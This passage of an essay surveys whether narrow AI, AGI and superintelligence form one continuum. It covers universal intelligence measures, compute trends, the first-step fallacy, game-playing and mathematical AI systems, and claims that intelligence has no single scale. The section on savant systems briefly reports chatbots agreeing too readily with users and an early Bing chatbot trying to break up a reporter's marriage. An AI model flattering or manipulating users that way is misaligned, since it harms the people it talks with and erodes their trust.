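Mathematicians have a partial answer. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Switching machines therefore raises an environment's complexity by at most the length of the interpreter, however complex the environment is. This guarantee is strong for long programs, where a few extra bits hardly matter, but weak here because each extra bit halves an environment's weight. In the toy example, the ranking flips even though no complexity changes by more than two bits.

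Hutter himself helped to push the objection much further. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that with an unlucky choice of machine AIXI can score close to zero. They take the first action that AIXI would choose and describe an environment that gives no reward ever again after that action, and full reward forever after any other. They then choose new weights that make this environment count for almost the whole score. AIXI still plans with the old weights, so it takes the action that forfeits the reward. A similar method can give any computable agent an almost perfect score, including one that does nothing. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

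Leike and Hutter also showed that any ranking of agents across all computable environments must come from the weights given to those environments. Without weights, one agent would rank above another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. No agent meets this standard, because for any rival, they can construct an environment that rewards exactly the rival's choices and punishes the agent's.

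Legg and Hutter had admitted in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but they argued that this should matter little in practice if the machine is simple. They expected highly intelligent agents to score well on any simple machine because such agents cope with many kinds of environments, and they found that the ranking of their basic agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

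In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the measure into a practical test. They accepted that there is no standard reference machine and that the choice affects what the measure rewards. A machine that resembles the programming language Lisp favours environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one like Prolog favours environments with logical rules. They chose a minimal language with eight symbols, added an instruction for randomness, and generated programs at random to serve as environments. This weights the environments automatically, since each extra bit in a program halves its chance of being generated.

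Legg and Veness ran six agents, most of them through 10,000 sampled environments at each setting. The agents ranged from one that acted at random to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. With 100,000 steps to learn in each environment, the agents finished in the expected order, with the random one last and MC-AIXI first. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or how the machine delivered observations and rewards, left the results broadly the same.

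This is encouraging but limited evidence. Legg and Veness call the result a single data point, and they varied the details of one machine, a much smaller change than moving from Lisp to Prolog. Several of their agents were refinements of one another, so almost any sensible test would have put them in the same order. MC-AIXI, which worked differently, lost its lead when the agents had less time to learn.

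The remaining reply is to choose weights that reflect the world people live in. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Genewein and colleagues are willing to give more weight to tasks "of current and future human interest", and say that their use of the measure is "not literal". Critics who like the general approach may prefer such a version. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

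Weights based on human interests make the scale less universal, since another species or culture might choose different ones. But they still support the comparison most important to the DeepMind report, between superintelligence and a median human. Superintelligence as the report describes it is better than large groups of experts at virtually every task people care about, so it ranks above a median human on almost any weighting of those tasks. As with Bostrom's baseline, the gap is so large that the choice of metric is unimportant. The order is much less certain for two systems with different strengths, which may include most systems between AGI and superintelligence.

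### The argument from trends

A continuum could exist without AI moving along it. The argument that it is moving, and quickly, concerns "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a new training method needs half the computation to reach the same result, a company's existing chips become worth twice as many. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends:

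- Better hardware has increased the computation that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year, for six decades.
- Investment in hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year.

These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10. At tenfold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billion-fold in ten. If developers used all of it to run today's systems after ten years, they could replace each copy running now with more copies than there are people on Earth.

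The argument does not depend entirely on rising investment, because better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work about fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that prices have recently fallen faster, by up to 13 times a year on average across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science, although competition between companies accounts for some of the fall.

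They caution that each of the three factors is uncertain, hardware perhaps least, and that multiplying them compounds the uncertainty, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. They consider tenfold cautious compared with published estimates. One recent estimate puts the gain from algorithms alone at six times a year. However, investment may not keep growing at its present rate, and more advanced systems may need so much more computation that running them does not become cheap.

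The largest uncertainty is how much ability increases with computation. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth in compute each year produces only steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues say that either is possible, as is anything in between. Scaling laws, the regular relations between computation and performance, have predicted improvement well over limited ranges. AI that speeds up AI research could make progress faster still, while physical and economic limits could make it level off.

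The figure for algorithms also depends on the choice of task. Researchers calculate it by measuring how much computation a newer method needs to match an older result, such as the 2012 performance of the image-recognition program AlexNet. They have found similar rates for language, over a shorter period and with less certainty. Tenfold growth in effective compute therefore applies to the kinds of task on which people have measured progress. The figure would be lower for a skill that algorithms have barely improved.

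Even so, the trends give little reason to think that human level is a natural stopping point. More computing power can make a machine think faster, hold more in its working memory and run in more copies, each with everything the original has learned. It does very little of this for a human brain. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. They describe four possible routes to superintelligence and the obstacles on each, which bear on whether the same process continues past human level.

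### Performance and generality as separate dimensions

Shane Legg also co-wrote DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", the grid described earlier, which rates performance and generality separately instead of giving a single number. When Morris and colleagues placed example systems in the grid in September 2023, four of the five levels of general AI were still empty.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
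|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the game-playing program AlphaZero | None; this would be superintelligence |

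The grid still includes a path to superintelligence, but a narrow system that improves only moves down the narrow column and never reaches the general one. AlphaFold could become much better at predicting protein shapes without becoming any more general. To count as general, a system needs a wide range of abilities, including the ability to learn new skills. Moving from narrow AI to AGI is therefore a different kind of change from moving from AGI to superintelligence, though the three-stage picture shows both as steps along one line.

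In the general column, a system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some. The language models of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at mathematics and most other tasks, so they received the lower rating. Morris and colleagues expected such unevenness to continue and proposed that developers publish each model's full mix of levels. They also warned that the order in which a system gains abilities may matter for safety. A system that learned a lot of chemical engineering before it learned to reason well about ethics could be dangerous, and its overall level would not show this.

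They also write that movement between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system able to learn new skills could advance much faster than before. They leave open which tasks a test of generality should include and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people are also uneven in their abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues, who treat the grid as a first step, say that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or reliably compare machines with people.

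Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, credit the grid with allowing a more nuanced discussion of what AI can do. But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that its two columns make generality all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality instead, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied the tasks are. These levels fit Kurzweil's account better than the grid does, because a program cannot become gradually less narrow if "narrow" and "general" are the only options. However, they also bring back the problem of weights, since someone has to decide what counts as one task and how different two tasks are.

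## The case that narrow successes are not steps towards general intelligence

Kurzweil expected engineers to broaden narrow programs until they became general. Critics of AI have doubted this since the 1950s, because a program can succeed at one task using methods that are useless for the next. They use the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the final goal. They dispute that narrow successes carry over to general intelligence, but most of them accept that machines might become generally intelligent in some other way.

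### The monkey in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for decades the best-known critic of AI, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating narrow successes as steps towards general intelligence. His *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) credits the term to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who took up machine translation in 1951. Bar-Hillel raised a similar doubt in his reply to John McCarthy's paper "Programs with common sense", reprinted in *Foundations of scientific research* (2012). McCarthy had proposed a program that would reason from everyday facts, and had worked out how it might plan a drive to the airport. Bar-Hillel thought the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He questioned even McCarthy's assumption that if one thing is "at" a second, and the second is "at" a third, then the first is at the third. The gap between McCarthy's general programme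 and the simple airport example seemed to him so large that he doubted whether anyone had taken even the first step across it.

Bar-Hillel's experience in machine translation had made him wary. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) recalls that by 1952 a simulated dictionary, which replaced Russian words with English ones, gave results that an expert reader could usually understand with some effort. Work on grammar promised further gains, but then researchers met a different kind of difficulty. In the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", the grammar leaves open whether the protons are slow too. A physicist usually knows from the context, but nothing in a dictionary or a grammar settles the question. Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic translation would never come close to the work of a good human translator, at least without a radical change of method.

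The radical change came from machine learning, which Bar-Hillel had dismissed, calling speculation about learning machines for translation premature at best. Today's translation systems are neural networks that learn from enormous collections of text, and they usually resolve this kind of ambiguity without anyone writing down the relevant physical facts. He was right, however, that better dictionaries would not be enough.

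Dreyfus's brother Stuart, then at the RAND Corporation, offered a well-known analogy. He said that treating narrow successes as steps towards general intelligence was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, and it could keep setting altitude records for years by climbing taller trees, but nothing it learned about climbing would help it build a rocket.

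Dreyfus thought that AI's narrow successes were not steps towards general intelligence because they left the problem of relevance unsolved. Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), believed that a few million facts would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus thought that storing facts was easy and that knowing which of them matter at a given moment was hard. Minsky's remedy was the "frame", a description of a typical situation, such as a birthday party, that lists the facts normally relevant to it. But a program must first recognise that the situation is a birthday party. If it needs another frame to do that, it needs a third to choose the second, and so on without end.

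Researchers of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the difficulty by working in "micro-worlds", artificial settings with only a few possibly relevant features, which the programmers chose in advance. The researchers assumed they could later extend the same techniques to ordinary life. According to Dreyfus, no such extension succeeded, because the simplification had removed the problem they would have to solve.

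Dreyfus saw the same assumption behind Rodney Brooks's move in the 1990s from insect-like robots to Cog, a humanoid that was supposed to acquire speech and coordinated hand movements. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who took part in the project, told Dreyfus that it had made progress on all its goals, though more slowly than expected. Dreyfus replied that this made sense only if human intelligence lay on a continuum with insect intelligence, so that every improvement to insect-like intelligence was a step towards human intelligence. By 2007 Cog was in a museum, and Brooks himself had wondered whether researchers were missing something fundamental about living systems.

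Some early successes are first steps, so naming the fallacy does not settle any particular case. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and aeroplanes crossed the Atlantic 16 years later. Unlike the monkey's climb, the flight worked by a method that could be extended, since wings and engines could both be made larger and better. Judging whether an AI success is a first step likewise requires knowing how the program succeeded.

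### Common sense as the missing piece

Mitchell revived the argument in 2021, when deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had renewed optimism. She gives three examples of systems that supporters had described as first steps towards something much larger: Deep Blue; Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*; and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Like Dreyfus, she calls common sense the "unexpected obstacle" on the assumed continuum.

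The obstacle has taken different forms over time. In the 1980s companies built expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. These systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on knowledge they did not notice they had, and so never wrote down. Neural networks do not need such rules, but Mitchell points out that they can learn shortcuts. For example, a network may score well at recognising cows by relying on the grass around them, then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A high score on a "reading comprehension" test may also reflect shortcuts, although the test's name suggests the full human ability.

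Mitchell also explains that the fallacy is tempting because people judge a task's difficulty by how hard they find it themselves. Yet chess has tended to be easier for machines than walking down a crowded pavement, a pattern called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. When DeepMind researchers described Go as one of the "most challenging of domains", Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging, and cited the psychologist Gary Marcus's observation that charades would be much harder for a machine. Mitchell does not say so, but research mathematics might also turn out to be easier for machines than people expected, as board games did. In that case, proving great theorems would not show that a machine was close to general intelligence.

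The fallacy at issue in this dispute is ambiguous. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop that Mitchell opened, describes it both as the belief that advances in one domain are advances towards general AI and as the belief that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a person's. The first belief could be true even if the second is false. A steam pump is very different from a locomotive, but engineers who improved pumps learned much of what they later needed for railways.

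### Skill and the ability to acquire it

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) gives the objection a more technical form. It restates the "core AGI hypothesis", which Goertzel named in 2014 and which holds that building systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from building systems with narrower scope and weaker generalisation. He reports that most researchers in the AGI community he helped to found have based their work on some version of this hypothesis. People who came to AGI through the recent success of neural networks tend to expect that gradual improvements to those networks will lead to it.

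Goertzel applied the hypothesis to the language models of 2023, which he preferred to call "closed-scope" rather than narrow. He thought they appeared general because they could do many of the tasks that people have demonstrated on the internet, far more than any one person can do. But he considered this set of tasks closed, because he thought a model trained on them could not add new ones as humanity does. Many things that people now do online were beyond anyone a century ago. He concluded that incrementally improving such models would not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, although they might become an important component of it.

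In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire one. He argues that people treat chess as a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing it, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for other things. A chess program does not need those abilities, because its builders can do the learning for it. Chollet thinks the intelligence in this case belongs to the engineers, and that the program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

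In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed the abilities he thought chess required, including planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning. Researchers inferred that a machine could master chess only by acquiring them. Chollet agrees that human players use these abilities. He argues that general abilities are enough to master chess, but that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general", because a programmer who wants only to win will take any available shortcut.

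Chollet argues that developers can give a system more skill without making it intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. He illustrates the second method with a program that only stores situations and what to do in each, then looks up the most similar one when it meets a new situation. With enough recorded play, such a program could master any video game, but it would understand nothing outside the recordings. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

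He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. The full formula averages over those tasks, gives more valuable ones more weight, and allows for different courses of training. At its centre, for a given level of skill, is a ratio:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system met in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game whose difficulty is 0.5. Both start with 10 units of prior knowledge, but one needs 90 units of experience and the other only 15. The first scores 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.005, and the second 0.5 ÷ 25, or 0.02. On this game the second is four times as intelligent, although both play equally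 well.

On Chollet's definition, a narrow system can get better at its task through years of further practice without becoming more intelligent. Deep Blue ranks very low on this definition because of how it acquired its skill, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure ranks it very low because chess is a small part of all possible environments. Someone who cares only about results may reject Chollet's definition, since a system that has already learned everything useful has little need to learn efficiently. It is harder to dismiss the empirical claim behind the definition, that skill gained from built-in knowledge or unlimited data should fail to transfer to other tasks. Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly, but said researchers would have to measure this directly rather than infer it from victories at games.

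### A missing adaptive stage

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a monograph that Boris Kriuk published in May 2026, accepts that there is a path from narrow to general AI but argues that the usual account of it leaves out the most important part. Kriuk says that to complete the path, a system must cover many tasks, adapt to new ones without a person retuning it, and change its own structure to suit the problem. He thinks that larger models have succeeded at the first, partly succeeded at the second and made almost no progress on the third, so he describes the result of increasing scale as "a very long pier" rather than a bridge.

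The intermediate stage he proposes is a system that performs well on many kinds of task without any hyperparameters that a person must set for each one. Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before or during training, such as the size of a network or how quickly it adjusts to errors. Kriuk scores a system's adaptivity as:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings a person must choose for a typical task, h_max is the number for a hand-tuned system, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the hand-tuned system's. A system that needs 5 settings where the hand-tuned system needs 50, and performs 95 per cent as well, scores 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Kriuk says no existing system has fully reached the adaptive stage.

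The proposal usefully draws attention to the human work behind a model that seems to run by itself. But the count depends on what qualifies as a setting, and Kriuk includes the choice of a prompt. By that standard, an employee who needs instructions is not fully adaptive either. As an example of structural rigidity, he says a large language model cannot turn into a decision tree, a simpler type of model that suits some problems better. But a current coding agent can write a decision tree, train it and choose its settings when asked. The network's own structure stays fixed, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants the problem solved. Kriuk offers a framework and no new experiments, so the case for a distinct stage depends on whether other researchers find the count worth tracking.

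### From Deep Blue to MuZero

The critics' claim is about what happens after a narrow success, and for several famous systems enough time has passed to check.

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. Its speed came from chips that could only be used for chess, and it evaluated positions with a scoring formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Neither the chips nor the formula had another use, and IBM retired the machine after the match. The search method, which follows possible moves and ignores branches that cannot affect the result, came from research done decades earlier. The parallel computer that housed the chips belonged to a standard IBM line that customers already used for other work. Chollet's harsh but fair summary is that researchers had learned how to build a chess program, and that the knowledge applied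 only to similar board games.

Watson looked more promising because *Jeopardy!* questions can be about anything. It beat two champions in 2011 by analysing the wording of each clue, searching a large store of documents for candidate answers, and running more than a hundred routines to score the evidence for each. IBM then tried to adapt it to advise doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on one such project before shelving it, and IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022. The following year the company reused the name for watsonx, a product built around general language models. Today's chatbots also search for documents before answering many questions, but a single general model processes them, and developers have abandoned Watson's collection of scoring routines. Mitchell notes that an IBM executive had said Watson could "read" all the world's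 health-care texts in seconds. If Watson had been able to read as people do, adapting it to medicine would have been much easier.

DeepMind's game-playing programs, by contrast, became less specialised. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, along with a search through possible continuations. Over the next three years, DeepMind kept the combination of networks, search and self-play but removed most of what was specific to Go.

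| System | Games | Human games to learn from | Rules supplied for planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi | No | Yes |
| MuZero (2019) | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games | No | No; it learned to predict the effects of its moves |

Removing the human games made the program stronger. AlphaGo Zero, which trained without them, won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. The anonymous post *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a 2021 reply to Mitchell, uses this history against her. It argues that once researchers had solved one such game, they could apply the techniques to a whole class of problems that involve searching through possible moves.

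Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games, which was a reasonable criticism at the time. By 2022, however, DeepMind had used MuZero to compress YouTube videos and a system based on AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks compute with.

Although the method became more general, the individual systems stayed narrow. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the copy that mastered chess could not play Go. All these tasks also have a clear score and allow unlimited practice, and Chollet expects skill to be easy to acquire under those conditions.

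### Mathematics, 2024 to 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest comparison, because specialised and general systems attempted the same competition one year apart. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero and wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by rule. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

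In 2025 Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini, its general language model, and OpenAI tested an experimental general reasoning model. Each solved five Olympiad problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the time limit for human contestants. Neither needed the hand translation or separate geometry program used earlier. The developers kept one practice from the specialised work, training a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Google had also given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general hints for Olympiad problems.

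The open problems solved in 2026 went further, since their solutions could not have been in the training data. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether it could contribute to research.

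In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, worked in parallel. They finished in about 88 hours, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

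OpenAI set the same model to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, so the company had not designed it for fluid problems. The model may still have been trained heavily in mathematics, and on this point the unit distance result is stronger evidence of generality. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, in a rival effort on related problems, relied on products that anyone can buy. Willison recounts that they worked with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex for almost a year.

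OpenAI published hundreds of further results on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377, while Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) counts 706. The most important was a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

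Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, identifies Claude as a large language model, the same broad type of system that writes letters and debugs code. But the work also relied on a person and a narrow tool. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Lean, which was and remains a narrow tool, checked the proof. It became much more valuable once general models could write in its language.

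These results count against the strictest reading of Goertzel's closed scope. In 2023 he listed limited multi-step reasoning and a lack of fundamental creativity among the weaknesses of language models, and general models have since answered questions that no person had answered. He could reply that they did so by recombining what people already knew. October's result gives that reply some support, since number theorists told Quanta Magazine that the proof used no new concepts and found unexpected connections between old ones. But much human discovery also consists of such connections, so the same reasoning would make most mathematicians closed-scope too.

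The proofs are weaker evidence that AI has become more capable in general. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution seems to require either new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Newell had reasoned similarly about chess. Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains such ideas. Williams raises the possibility that the ability involved extends little beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the proofs would be narrow successes by a system with broad abilities, and the critics' warning would apply to them too.

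### GPT-3 and the reverse route

GPT-3 now looks like a poor choice for one of Mitchell's three false first steps. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and found that it could learn some new tasks from a few examples in its input, without retraining. In 2022 the company built ChatGPT by further training a model from the improved GPT-3.5 series. For its later language models, OpenAI kept the initial training on text and added training on human judgements of the model's answers, then on problems with checkable solutions. GPT-3 therefore led directly to the general models of 2026, unlike Deep Blue or Watson.

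The 2021 reviewer had argued that GPT-3 was already "kinda general". On a rough guess, if a program that has mastered chess has 0.001 per cent of general intelligence, GPT-3 had 1 per cent, which is three orders of magnitude above the chess program and only two below 100 per cent. The numbers are invented, and counting in orders of magnitude makes GPT-3 look closer to general intelligence, but the comparison has held up better than Mitchell's list. The reviewer also agreed with Mitchell that the first-step fallacy is real, and suggested that researchers fit their methods so closely to a task that an advance can look more general than it is.

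GPT-3's success gives only limited support to the carry-over claim, because GPT-3 was hardly a narrow system. It could translate, summarise and write simple code, though badly by today's standards. Developing it into better models made a weakly general system more general, and someone could accept that while still holding that chess and quiz programs were not steps towards general intelligence.

However, OpenAI trained it on a narrow task, next-word prediction, which engineers had used for decades for modest purposes such as speech recognition and text entry. The result is an exception to Chollet's rule that there is no path from the specific to the general, probably because text covers almost everything people do. A chess program can win without any of the abilities Newell listed. A program that predicts text can also take shortcuts, but a shortcut that works for recipes is little use for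 legal judgments or proofs, and improving at all of them at once appears to require broader abilities. Newell's inference from the task to the abilities behind it failed for chess but has held up much better for text.

Since GPT-3, specialist skill has often come after general training. OpenAI made the first version of Codex in 2021 by training a GPT-3 model further on publicly available code. The models that solved open problems in 2026 had general training first and reached expert level in mathematics afterwards. Chollet's argument allows for this order, since general abilities are enough to master a particular skill. The order fits poorly with the view that general AI grows out of narrow AI, because some of the most impressive specialist achievements have come from general systems.

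### What carries over

The carry-over claim can refer to systems, to infrastructure and investment, or to methods, and the record is different for each.

The continuity thesis mostly fails if it means that narrow systems themselves develop into general ones. Nobody developed Deep Blue, Watson or AlphaGo into a general intelligence. GPT-3 did lead to general models through further training and larger successors, but it was broad from the start. Narrow programs more often remain in use as tools, as Lean has. A general model that needs to play chess well can use a chess program without having learned anything from it.

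Narrow successes have brought infrastructure and investment to more general research, but that is little evidence that they are steps towards general intelligence. Google developed special chips for neural networks that ran both AlphaGo and its language products. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, then best known for a program that had taught itself Atari games, and it later funded more general research. However, the graphics chips used to train the first successful deep networks were made for video games, which nobody regards as a stage in the development of intelligence. Publicity about narrow successes can also do harm. Mitchell describes how the expert systems of the 1980s raised hopes they could not meet, after which funding collapsed and the field's reputation suffered so badly that in 1990 she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

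The claim that narrow successes are steps towards general intelligence does hold for some methods. The best example comes from machine translation, the field that Bar-Hillel gave up on. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Work on one narrow task thus produced the central component of today's general systems. Companies also train models to reason partly by trial and error against a clear score, a method DeepMind developed on games. Watson's scoring routines and Deep Blue's chess formula did not carry over to general systems.

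It was clear fairly early that these systems differed in how much they depended on parts built for one task. DeepMind could take the Go-specific parts out of AlphaGo and the rest worked better, and the transformer contained almost nothing specific to translation. Without its chess chips and its chess formula, Deep Blue would have been an ordinary computer running an old search method. A narrow success is better evidence of progress towards general intelligence when researchers have removed the parts specific to the task and the method still works on something else. The victory itself, however impressive, gives little indication of this, and for AlphaGo the first good evidence came more than a year after the match with Lee.

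## The case that intelligence has no single scale

Dreyfus and Mitchell doubted that success at one task leads towards general intelligence. Other critics doubt that "more intelligent" has a single meaning for all minds and machines. If they are right, narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence cannot be points on one line, whatever methods developers use.

### Kelly's missing ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), on his blog The Technium, that intelligence has no single scale. He observes that technical people tend to picture intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, which makes it easy to imagine intelligence rising past the human level. Kelly compares this picture to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every species alive today has an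 equally long line of ancestors, so a more accurate diagram is a disc with humans, cockroaches and bacteria all on the rim.

Kelly then asks how one would rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. There is no single scientific measure for ranking them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, but many of its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each of which comes in degrees.

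The comparison with evolution is weak, because species with equally long ancestries can still differ greatly in intelligence. The list of animals is better evidence, but it only shows that some minds have no clear order. Almost everyone would still rank a gorilla above a clam in intelligence.

Kelly expected future AI to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman, much as an aeroplane flies in a way that no bird does. He also predicted that no single system would do everything better than people, because engineers always face trade-offs and specialised designs outperform general-purpose ones. This prediction looks weaker now, because trade-offs are strict only when resources are fixed, and AI developers keep increasing theirs. In mathematics, general language models outscored DeepMind's specialised Olympiad systems within a year.

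### Schneider's savant systems

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, distinguishes two meanings of AGI. She calls a system "strict AGI" if its cognitive abilities are indistinguishable from a normal human's. More broadly, general intelligence is the ability to combine information from different senses and subjects and to respond flexibly to new situations. Dogs and octopuses have this ability, and Schneider thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT do too.

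She calls these chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed humans in some areas and fall well short in others. They could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they invented facts, agreed too readily with their users and sometimes behaved erratically. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Humans have different weaknesses, such as a working memory that holds only about three to seven items.

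To turn a savant system into strict AGI, developers would have to remove its strengths as well as its weaknesses. Schneider doubts that anyone would hold back a superhuman ability just to satisfy a definition. This is persuasive, but most researchers define AGI more broadly, usually as a system *at least* as capable as a person, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Schneider therefore gives good reasons to expect no humanlike stage, but these are not reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive.

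### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on Schneider's account but replace the word "savant", which they say many autistic people dislike, partly because of the stereotype that links autism with isolated extraordinary talents. They instead call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". These words describe how similar a mind is to ours, either in its behaviour or in the processes behind it, and imply no ranking. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider AI stranger than both because it shares no evolutionary history or biological needs with us.

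That may overstate the strangeness of language models, at least in their behaviour. Developers train them on human writing, and Genewein and colleagues note that this seems to give them some grasp of human abstractions. But the main argument does not depend on how strange AI is. It can be set out as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
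2. The possible goals and environments are extremely numerous, and an agent can do well in some and badly in others.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to sort them into types and decide how much each type counts.
4. A single total for an agent's intelligence requires such a sorting and weighting.
5. Therefore, any single total is arbitrary.

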